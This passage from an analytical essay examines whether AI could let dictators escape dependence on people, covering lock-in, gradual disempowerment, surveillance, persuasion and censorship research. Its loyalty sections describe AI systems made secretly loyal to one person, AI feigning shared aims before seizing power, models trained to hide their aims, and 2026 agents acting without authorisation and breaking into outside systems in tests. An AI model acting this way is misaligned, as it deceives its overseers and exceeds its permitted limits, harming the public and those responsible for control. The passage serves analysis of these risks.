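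Caplan thinks the change of leaders was decisive. The founders were fanatics who would kill to keep control, but their successors were less committed and lost faith in their own system because they knew that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Caplan argued bluntly on Econlib (2010) that Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues were not evil enough to stay in power, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and kept ruling.

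A totalitarian state could try to protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting them off from the world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals in technology and wealth. Caplan called this "the totalitarian dilemma" in extracts from the draft chapter on Econlib (2005). Japan faced a similar problem when it almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

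A world state would escape the dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with, and its officials could not see people living better in other countries. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession as the main technological one. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, roughly estimated the chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century at below 1 per cent. Both figures are guesses, because no regime has ever ruled the whole world.

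Guriev's *Gorbachev vs. Deng* reviews a history by Chris Miller that explains the Soviet collapse differently. Miller argues that Gorbachev understood China's reforms well and tried to copy them, but powerful farming and industrial lobbies blocked him, and the state went bankrupt. On this account, the regime lacked the capacity to change course, and a more ruthless leader would have inherited the same bankrupt economy. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* gives more support to Caplan, stressing that Gorbachev was born after the revolution and came to power when the Soviet Union had already lost a sixty-year competition with the West.

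China poses a problem for Caplan's argument if his argument is about whether regimes survive. Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of Mao's programme after seeing how far China had fallen behind, yet the Party stayed in power, and he was ruthless enough to send the army into Beijing in 1989. Succession ended totalitarian rule there without ending one-party rule. So a change of leader can transform how a regime treats people even when the regime survives, as it did in most of the cases Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied.

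A world state would also lack some things that help dictators stay in power. One Econlib reader objected that it would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. It also could not call in a neighbour's troops, as Bahrain's monarchy did. Its own generals could still overthrow its rulers, and countries' own generals have removed far more rulers than foreign armies have.

### If dictators did not age

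If death and succession are what limit tyranny, a dictator who never aged should be much more dangerous. Caplan has put the chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 per cent, had he lived. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed. He described his own estimate in an interview, Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He had taken databases of political leaders and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which treats a leader's risk of losing power as

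*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b* × *x*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the basic risk after *t* years in office, *x* is a characteristic such as the leader's age, and *b* measures how much that characteristic raises or lowers the risk. Once he knew the effect of age, Sandberg could calculate how long the same leaders would last if they did not age.

Sandberg estimated that dictators would rule for about four years longer if they did not age, on top of an average of about 12. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of his competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because he is ageing. In Sandberg's account, few dictators die of natural causes. Most are removed by ambitious people around them, who would still be there if nobody aged. When Finnveden and colleagues cited the estimate in 2022, they listed the full results as forthcoming, so it deserves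 less confidence than a published study would.

For Stalin to have had an 80 per cent chance of staying in power from 1953 to 2018, his risk of losing it would have had to be about 0.3 per cent a year. Even monarchs, the safest autocrats in the data that Geddes and colleagues use, lose power to something other than natural death or invasion at a rate of about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, Stalin would have had less than a 4 per cent chance of lasting until 2018. Caplan can reply that Stalin was safer than other autocrats because he had already killed or terrorised everyone who might have replaced him. That would justify a figure below 5 per cent, but nobody has the data to show that it should be fifteen times lower.

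Sandberg's average is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a few dictators could gain far more than the average. If nine in ten gained nothing from an end to ageing, because their colleagues would remove them anyway, and the tenth gained 40 years, the average gain would still be four years. The tenth would probably be someone like Stalin or Mao, who subdued his allies and died in office. The average gain may also be growing. Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. The explanations he examines include better medicine and better methods of holding on to power. If colleagues now remove dictators less often than they used to, old age ends more of their careers, and a model based on past leaders will underestimate what a ruler would gain from an end to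 ageing.

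## Whether AI would free rulers from needing people

A dictator who never aged would still need guards who could shoot him and officials who could ignore him. Several recent works argue that AI could free him from these people too. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to fight, administer and produce for them.
2. These people could restrain a ruler by refusing to cooperate.
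3. AI systems will be able to do the same work.
4. A ruler could make the systems loyal to himself, so they would not refuse.

If all four are true, a ruler could stay in power without consent, legitimacy or even acquiescence. He would not care why the bookkeeper at the bus depot keeps quiet, because he would need neither her work nor a policeman willing to arrest her.

Finnveden and colleagues take this argument furthest. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They distinguish two ways people have overthrown their own governments. In the first, essential supporters such as the army carried out a coup or stood aside while others did. In the second, rebels won even though the regime's supporters kept opposing them. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals did all its critical work, the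 regime would have no essential human supporters who could defect. Rebels could not defeat the AI systems if the regime was far enough ahead of the population in military and economic power. Strikes and boycotts, on which Gandhi and Sharp relied, would fail because the regime would not need what people withheld.

Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that AGI would make lock-in feasible. After lock-in, some important feature of the long-term future is far more predictable than before and very unlikely to change. They think an institution run by AI could spend at least millions of years pursuing almost any goals its founders chose, though they don't claim that anyone is likely to build one. Their argument assumes the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so it explains how a regime could keep such power but not how it would get it.

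80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes three routes by which a small group might gain extreme power. The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to seize a government, for instance by controlling enough military robots to stage a coup. The second is economic. A company or country could become so rich from AI that it could bypass other institutions, and a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to serve its voters. The third is what 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference, in which secrecy, biased AI advisers or the speed of events keep most people from understanding what is happening in time to stop it. The experts it consulted disagree about which route matters most. Only the power grab requires AI systems that would break the law for whoever controls them, so the economic route could make most people's cooperation unnecessary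 even if every AI system obeyed the law.

### Whether being needed protected people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes three ways in which governments depend on their citizens. A government that lives on taxes has a reason to keep its people educated and productive. A government that relies on soldiers and police can't do too much harm to the families they come from, and it risks having its orders refused. Governments also rely on judges and clerks, who use their own judgement in applying the law. Kulveit and his colleagues think this dependence may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

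The Romanian soldiers who stopped shooting in 1989 are an example of such a restraint. But many people whom rulers needed had no protection. Plantation owners needed their slaves, and Stalin needed the peasants whose grain he seized. Being needed helps people only if enough of them can refuse together and survive the punishment.

A ruler may treat people worse because he needs them. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 largely because so many of its workers were leaving for the West. 80,000 Hours points out that a ruler who was certain of staying in power would have less reason to censor people or torture dissidents, though he might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. He would also have less reason to build schools or hospitals, or to care whether people had enough to eat, so whether they lived well would depend on what he wanted.

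### The comparison with oil states

In some countries, rulers already tax their people little because the government gets most of its income from sources such as oil exports. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments funded by AI could become similarly indifferent to their citizens.

The change in revenue could be large. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood in which the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of national income, is

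(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε* × (1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. Workers in the United States receive about 60 per cent of national income, so *α* is about 0.4. If *ε* is 0.5 (an invented figure), the government could raise at most 46 per cent of national income by taxing labour. If AI pushed *α* up to 0.9, the maximum would fall below 10 per cent, and the government would have to raise most of its revenue from other sources.

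Irwin and his co-authors propose that governments adopt a surcharge on the use of AI models before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. The tax would replace people's lost income and could pay for pensions and hospitals, but it would not restore their lost leverage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution of this kind leaves people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them.

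Researchers disagree about how much oil helps autocrats. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data from 1971 to 1997 to compare 113 countries and found that those exporting more oil were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending weaken the demand for representation, oil pays for security forces, and oil wealth doesn't bring the changes in education and work that often precede democracy.

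Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil countries may differ from others for reasons that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been an absolute monarchy anyway. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they instead followed individual countries over long periods, some going back to the nineteenth century. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and many of the results pointed slightly towards democracy.

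Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s, partway through these long periods. Until then, foreign companies controlled most of the oil and kept much of the profit. After governments nationalised the industry, oil did make a transition to democracy less likely. The reply is reasonable because oil money can help only a ruler who receives it. It also suggests that a ruler would gain little from AI if foreign companies kept most of the profit.

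*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015) fits the argument about AI less well. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found that rising oil income prolonged autocratic regimes mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats, and that it was associated with higher military spending. Oil money may therefore have helped rulers keep the loyalty of soldiers they still needed.

Oil states also need people to produce the oil. In the autumn of 1978, striking workers cut Iran's output from almost 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million within weeks, which helped bring down the Shah. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending on wages, housing and other benefits. He did not need his subjects' taxes, but he evidently thought their acquiescence was worth paying for. So oil states can show what happens when a ruler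 doesn't need taxes, but not what would happen if he didn't need soldiers either.

The small Gulf monarchies come closer to that case. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population and do most of the work, so a strike by citizens would do limited damage. Yet the rulers share a great deal of wealth with their citizens, which counts against the idea that rulers always neglect people whose labour they can do without. This offers little reassurance to a country of 100 million, because Gulf citizens are few, cheap to satisfy relative to the oil revenue, and often tied to the ruling family through tribe or marriage. The foreign workers, who have no such ties, get much less.

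### Whether AI could do the work

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours uses these figures to show how many people someone must currently persuade or pay to do something large. It also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance that all human occupations could be automated only by 2116. Because the two questions are so similar, the 69-year gap is a reason to distrust both dates.

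By the autumn of 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, were writing much of the code at leading AI companies and completing some research tasks that would take a skilled person days. But according to the companies, people still set the priorities and often had to step in on the longer tasks. Software is also an unusually easy case because a programmer can test code before using it and undo a mistake afterwards, while a commander can't undo a shooting. Nobody has yet run an army, a tax office or a power grid without people, so the claim that AI could replace them all is a forecast. But agents have improved so quickly that their present need for supervision isn't good evidence against it.

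Automation of physical work is further behind. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. It acknowledges that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

A ruler could benefit from AI long before it could do everything. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when other forces did not intervene, so a plotter might need only a modest number of robots. Holding a country for decades takes much more, because someone has to repair the robots, generate the electricity and grow the food.

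Until machines can do all of that, the people who remain may become more powerful. Suppose a ruler pays 100,000 soldiers $10,000 a year each, or $1 billion in all. He replaces them with machines that cost $800 million a year and need 2,000 technicians. With the remaining $200 million he can pay each technician $100,000, ten times a soldier's wage, and 2,000 people are far easier to watch than 100,000. He also no longer risks soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd of their neighbours. But a few hundred technicians could disable his whole army, and they would find it easier to conspire than tens of thousands of soldiers would. Partial automation could therefore make him safer from the public but more vulnerable to insiders, who have removed far more dictators than crowds have.

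### Whether AI would stay loyal

Forethought expects pressure for AI systems to obey the law, particularly in the armed forces, and does not expect them to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. But it gives several reasons why this pressure might fail. A head of state is often commander-in-chief and can plausibly insist that military robots obey him. In a war, the government may deploy them before anyone has tested them properly. It's also hard to specify what a robot should do when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal. Developers might train it to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, and it might then carry out an illegal order in a crisis.

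Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but really serves one person. The head of an AI company who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could then make its successors secretly loyal to him too, including those the army buys. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their aims, but Forethought says that, as of 2025, the deception was basic and easy to discover.

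Both Forethought and 80,000 Hours recommend training AI to follow the law. This would help most where independent courts can overrule the head of state, and much less where the ruler writes the laws. In March 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without it. After that, an AI that always obeyed the law could have served him well. Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders that their government considers lawful, as Major General Xu Qinxian did in Beijing in 1989. To replace that check, developers would have to build AI systems that also refuse some lawful orders, and few governments would want to buy them.

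Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will stay within their orders. In 2026 leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had taken actions no one had authorised and had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Mistakes in setting up the tests explain some of this, but a ruler who entrusted his survival to such agents today would still be taking a serious risk.

An AI agent that exceeds its orders is a problem for the ruler, but it does little to protect his subjects. Xu refused because he objected to what the army was about to do, whereas such an agent may be pursuing its task too hard. It might, for example, arrest more protesters than the general asked for. The incidents of 2026 therefore cast doubt on whether AI would reliably obey, but they give no reason to think that it would refuse when a decent person would.

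Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but they think a dominant regime would face an easier version of it. The regime could make do with AI of roughly human ability and could use slow and expensive safety checks because it would have no rivals to keep up with. To stop its systems' goals from changing over time, it could regularly reset them to a tested state. It could also put important decisions to a vote among several systems.

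Voting can work very well against random errors. If each of five systems has a 5 per cent chance of making a disloyal choice, and they fail independently, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.1 per cent. But copies of the same model may share a flaw that makes all five fail at once, and a hacker who can get into one can probably get into the others. Finnveden and his co-authors name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether others could amass enough power to threaten such a regime.

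Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw or a successful hack turns the whole force against the regime, and that nothing else threatens it. The regime would have an even chance of lasting 69 years, about five times the median life of a regime with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year. Imperfectly loyal AI could therefore still make an autocracy much more durable than today's, but the regime would almost certainly fall within a thousand years.

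It also matters whether the systems are loyal to a person or to an office. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they had to be confident that the army and the security police would go along. If AI forces had obeyed whoever led the Party, a vote among a few men would have been enough, and Khrushchev would have been less secure. A ruler could avoid this by making the systems loyal to him personally, but his colleagues would have good reason to stop him before he finished. If he succeeded, the regime would face a new difficulty when he died, though Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems could store a detailed record of what a founder wanted and keep applying it, so he might not need an heir.

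### Dependence on suppliers and rivals

A common objection is that opposition parties, companies and foreign governments could use AI too. 80,000 Hours accepts that power might stay distributed for this reason, especially if no developer gains a lasting lead. Forethought is less hopeful. It expects rising costs to leave fewer companies at the frontier, and thinks governments and companies will keep the most dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design and hacking, from the public.

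An opposition group with access to an AI model may also still have less power than the government. It can write better leaflets and perhaps organise more safely, but the government may own the armed drones and the data centres. Even if dangerous capabilities did spread widely, people might not be freer, because a local militia with its own drones could rule a town as harshly as a dictator could. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) warns that AGI could either give the state unprecedented means of control or empower private groups so much that the state can no longer govern.

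Most rulers would also depend on foreign suppliers for AI. Irwin and colleagues point out that a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips and nearly all the leading AI companies, while other countries have to rent computing power from them. If a dictator in a poor country replaced his soldiers with AI, a company in California or Beijing might be able to switch off his army.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects large AI companies to become political powers. They could deny a country access to critical systems, which would in effect be a national strike like those that bus drivers and oil workers could launch in the past. If Carvalho is right, automation would shift the power to strike from a country's workers to the companies that supply its AI. He presents this as part of a catastrophic scenario that may well be unlikely.

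A regime that depends on a foreign AI supplier would be in a similar position to Communist Poland's rulers, who relied on Soviet troops. It could look completely secure until the supplier's policy changes, and several regimes with the same supplier could fall together, as those of Eastern Europe did in 1989.

This dependence has limits, because chips go on working for years after delivery and nobody can recall a model that a government has already copied onto its own machines. The governments of the United States and China can also pressure or take over the leading companies, which are based there. The objection is therefore strong for most of the world's autocracies but weak for the countries where an AI-backed ruler would be most dangerous to everyone else. Even where it is strong, the leverage belongs to the supplier, which may have no interest in how the ruler treats his people.

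### When no human directs the AI systems

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) doubts that autocrats could control advanced AI. He argues that law works by setting rules for what people ought to do and punishing them if they break those rules. An autonomous AI system is not a legal person, and punishment does not deter it, so the law can't hold it to account. As states build such systems into their basic functions, they lose control over those functions, and Veitch thinks authoritarian states are just as vulnerable to this as democracies.

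Veitch is right that a ruler could not frighten a machine with prison or threaten its children, as he can with an official. But the ruler could still switch it off or retrain it, at least while he understood what it was doing and someone else could do its job. Veitch's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't show that any autocrat has lost power this way. Even so, 80,000 Hours suggests that people will be less willing to attempt a power grab with AI if they think the AI might turn on them.

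Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a rebellion by AI systems or a plot by a ruler. A company that has a person check every decision is slower than its competitors, so it checks fewer. A government does the same because it fears falling behind other countries. Ministers start by asking AI systems for advice on a bill, later let the systems draft it, and eventually rely on them to explain what the existing law means. Each system may do exactly what its users asked, but no person or group would be directing the overall outcome.

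People might live well under such an arrangement. Kulveit and his co-authors call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people are rich and safe but have little influence over society's direction. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Such a system would be hard to overthrow. Opponents of a dictator know whom to remove, and his colleagues may do it for them. Where nobody is in charge, voters can remove a minister, but the next one will consult the same AI systems and probably receive the same advice. However, there would be no dictator to defend the arrangement by force. Parliaments would still have the legal power to require human approval for important decisions, and people could campaign for this without risking prison.

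Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a country that slowed down would fall behind others, and AI companies would use their growing wealth to lobby against restrictions. The incentives they describe are plausible, but they may overstate how completely competition determines what governments do. Several rich countries still use juries, for example, although judges alone would be quicker and cheaper. Governments could also agree to keep people in charge of certain decisions, although each would be tempted to cheat.

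AI systems might instead come to pursue goals of their own. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people keep building more capable systems without solving alignment, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world. Forethought adds that someone might carry out a coup with AI systems that only pretended to share his aims, and rule only until those systems took power themselves.

AI systems that seized power would need the same things as human rulers. At first they would probably depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, and those people could refuse. Refusing would do less damage as robots took over these jobs, and people might not recognise what was happening until the systems no longer needed their work.

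## Whether AI surveillance and persuasion can secure compliance

Until machines can do all of a ruler's work, he depends on people who could refuse to do it. AI might help him secure their compliance through surveillance, which could make opposition more dangerous, and through persuasion, which could change what people believe. Police forces have bought AI for surveillance for more than a decade, so researchers have measured some of its effects. The evidence on persuasion is newer and comes mainly from one democracy.

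### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best measurement of how surveillance affects protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines two sets of Chinese records. One lists 9,267 incidents of local unrest that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020. The other is a government database of about 3 million purchases, which includes 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

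When unrest in a prefecture (roughly, a city and the countryside around it) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras. A year later they were hiring fewer police officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

These purchases make AI's effect on protest hard to measure, because the places with the most AI also tend to have the most unrest. Beraja and his co-authors used the weather to address this problem. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether anyone protested in a given prefecture. They identified the weather in which unrest was most likely, then checked whether that weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

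An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, so weather that would normally bring four additional incidents brought three. An equivalent increase in both AI and cameras reduced the effect by at least half, though cameras alone made no difference. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought also made no difference, which counts against the possibility that cities with more AI were calmer only because they were better run.

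Although the weather was close to random, the purchases weren't, so some of the effect may be due to other things the same police forces did, such as recruiting informers. The estimate is also imprecise, and in ordinary weather AI made hardly any difference. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were demands and threats, many of them far less serious than an attempt to bring down the Party. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

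The companies also gained. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some were for shops and other commercial customers. Winning such a contract also roughly tripled a company's chance of starting to export. A government that buys AI to control protest may therefore be helping to fund better AI that it will later buy.

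### Stopping a protest at its first movers

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found photographs of him on social media, used facial recognition to find him, and detained him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about $300. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights.

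Glukhin resembles the first person in Kuran's society of ten, whose open opposition eventually drew in eight others. If police remove that first person before anybody notices, the second person stays at home, and so do the rest. The government has to find only one person in ten and doesn't need to know what the others think.

Facial recognition may also raise people's thresholds. People feel safe in a large crowd partly because police can't arrest everyone in it. If cameras have recorded the marchers' faces, police can visit them later and state employers can dismiss them. But this frightens people only if they expect the government to survive, because nobody will use the recordings against the protesters if they win.

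Budapest's 2025 Pride march partly tested whether facial recognition can deter protest. In March, Viktor Orbán's government changed the law so that police could ban the march and use facial recognition to identify anyone who attended. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros. Most estimates put attendance on 28 June at between 100,000 and 200,000, several times the previous record, and many people seem to have come because of the ban. The police later said they would not penalise participants. The march is weak evidence of what people would do in Moscow, where protesters risk prison and not just a fine.

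In November 2022, crowds in China protested against Covid restrictions despite the world's largest network of surveillance cameras. Police then traced many of the participants through phone records and video, and protests on that scale did not resume. The government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, so it is impossible to say whether people stayed at home mainly out of fear or because they had got what they wanted.

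More recent research describes these systems but does not measure their effect on protest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including facial-recognition vans in Britain, the Sfera system in Moscow, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang. It reports some of the same problems in democracies and autocracies, such as police using records that other agencies had collected for other purposes, and staff often failing to check the systems' output as they were supposed to. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement from China for the more capable AI of 2025 and 2026, which can also read messages and transcribe calls.

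Surveillance can deter people from acting on their private opposition, but it doesn't reduce that opposition and may increase it. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and roughly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million. Its officers knew most of the active dissidents by name, but that helped them very little once 70,000 people were marching in Leipzig and nobody was willing to give the order to shoot. AI could do the Stasi's work far more cheaply and might identify the first protesters sooner. But the people it deterred would still be ready to march, and they might do so if a hack or a quarrel within the security forces disabled the system for a week.

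### How well AI persuades

A ruler would be safer if people agreed with him. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people recruited online, that tested how well AI can change opinions. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic.

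The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics by vote, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them tried again after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

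| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders who made more factual claims changed opinions more, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

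In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers again asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their opinions. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

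### From a changed opinion to loyalty

Changing someone's opinion of a policy is much easier than making them loyal to a regime. The participants were discussing proposals that many of them had probably thought about very little, and AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. A woman who has lived under the same ruler for twenty years has plenty of her own evidence about the regime. If the local hospital turned her mother away, a chatbot is unlikely to persuade her that the hospital is good. She would also know who was behind the chatbot, whereas the participants had no reason to suspect their partner of working for the government. Loyalty can also require far more than part of a £1 bonus, as it did of the people who faced tanks for Erdoğan.

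In other respects the experiments may underestimate what a government could do. It could build a chatbot into the app people use to book medical appointments and repeat its arguments every week for years, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations. Their participants also returned to a country where newspapers, friends and rival parties could undo the effect. A ruler can block some of those influences, and nobody knows how long the effect would last if people heard only one side.

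A ruler might not be able to tell whether persuasion was working. The British participants had nothing to fear from disagreeing, but someone who suspected that a chatbot was reporting to the police would quickly say it had convinced her, whether or not it had.

It may be easier for a ruler to change what people believe about each other. A person who detests the government will still stay at home if she thinks almost everyone else supports it. Buckley and his co-authors found that some people in Russia withdrew their support for Putin when they heard that others had done so. A ruler can try to prevent this by filling the internet with imaginary supporters. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government was fabricating about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly cheerful distractions. People had to write those posts, but AI could write many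 more and answer replies.

### Propaganda and censorship in language models

People increasingly ask AI systems for information, which gives governments a reason to influence the answers. Chinese rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they release a public service. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the questions, and DeepSeek, the most recent of them, refused about 36 per cent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 per cent.

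DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The differences between the Chinese and foreign models were much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology can't explain them all. Pan and Xu suspect the regulations are the cause but say their comparison can't prove it.

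A false answer may serve a ruler better than a refusal. Someone who asks about Liu and gets no answer learns that the subject is forbidden and may look elsewhere, but if she reads that he was a Japanese scientist, she has no reason to look further. Guriev and Treisman's informational autocrats hide their censorship for much the same reason.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined which requests ten models refused. Chinese models were more likely to refuse a request about political activity in China than the same request about a foreign or imaginary country. They were also more likely to refuse to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Similarly, King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that China's human censors left a lot of harsh criticism online but removed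 posts that might bring people together. The models were less selective than the human censors, since they also refused some criticism that could not have helped anyone organise. The strictest models were not the hardest to trick into answering.

State media can also affect foreign models, whose developers train them on text from the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined a large public collection of such text. Among its English-language pages from state-owned or state-funded media, the share from outlets under state editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent broadcasters blocked the software that collects the pages. State media of every kind made up only about 0.2 per cent of the English pages in 2025, but nearly 18 per cent of the pages in Uyghur. When Li and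 colleagues had models consult one country's state media about a territorial dispute, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims.

Developers can filter some propaganda out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this with Russian state propaganda, on the grounds that Russian law has suppressed other views on the same subjects. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that the region a model comes from also influences how it rates political figures. All of this research measures what models write, but a biased answer may have little effect on a reader who already distrusts the subject or the source.

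### The dictator's dilemma

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that the more a dictator frightens people, the less he knows about how much support he has, because frightened people hide their opinions from him. He can't tell real supporters from people who are pretending, either in the general public or among the colleagues who could remove him. Wintrobe thought that dictators therefore overpay, giving powerful groups much more money and many more jobs than they would need to if they knew who was loyal.

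Fear also hides policy failures from rulers. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials afraid of seeming disloyal reported imaginary harvests, and the government kept taking grain from starving villages. Rulers therefore have a reason to tolerate some criticism. A complaint about a corrupt mayor is useful to the central government as long as it doesn't lead to a street protest.

AI monitoring could help a government learn whether people support it, because it can draw on what they do as well as what they say. A bookkeeper may praise the government in every survey while her phone records show that she reads a banned newspaper. This behaviour is informative as long as she doesn't know it is monitored, but people change their behaviour once they find out what the police look for. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that the surveillance platform in Xinjiang flagged people who used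 too much electricity or avoided their front door, and a family that hears about this will start using the front door to avoid being flagged.

To recognise hidden opponents, the software also has to learn from records of people who turned out to be opponents, but preference falsification keeps most opponents out of those records. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he tested software that learns to censor Chinese posts and found that it became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people began to say what they thought. Adding material from freer countries improved its accuracy.

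Even with a perfect record of private opinions, the ruler would not know what people would do in a crisis, since many of them don't know that themselves.

Some rulers don't need accurate surveillance, because they are willing to punish anyone who looks suspicious. Leaked Chinese documents show that in one week of June 2017 the Xinjiang platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and formally arrested or detained another 706. Locking up that many people may well catch most of the organisers, but it also gives the detainees' relatives a grievance and everyone else a stronger reason to hide what they think.

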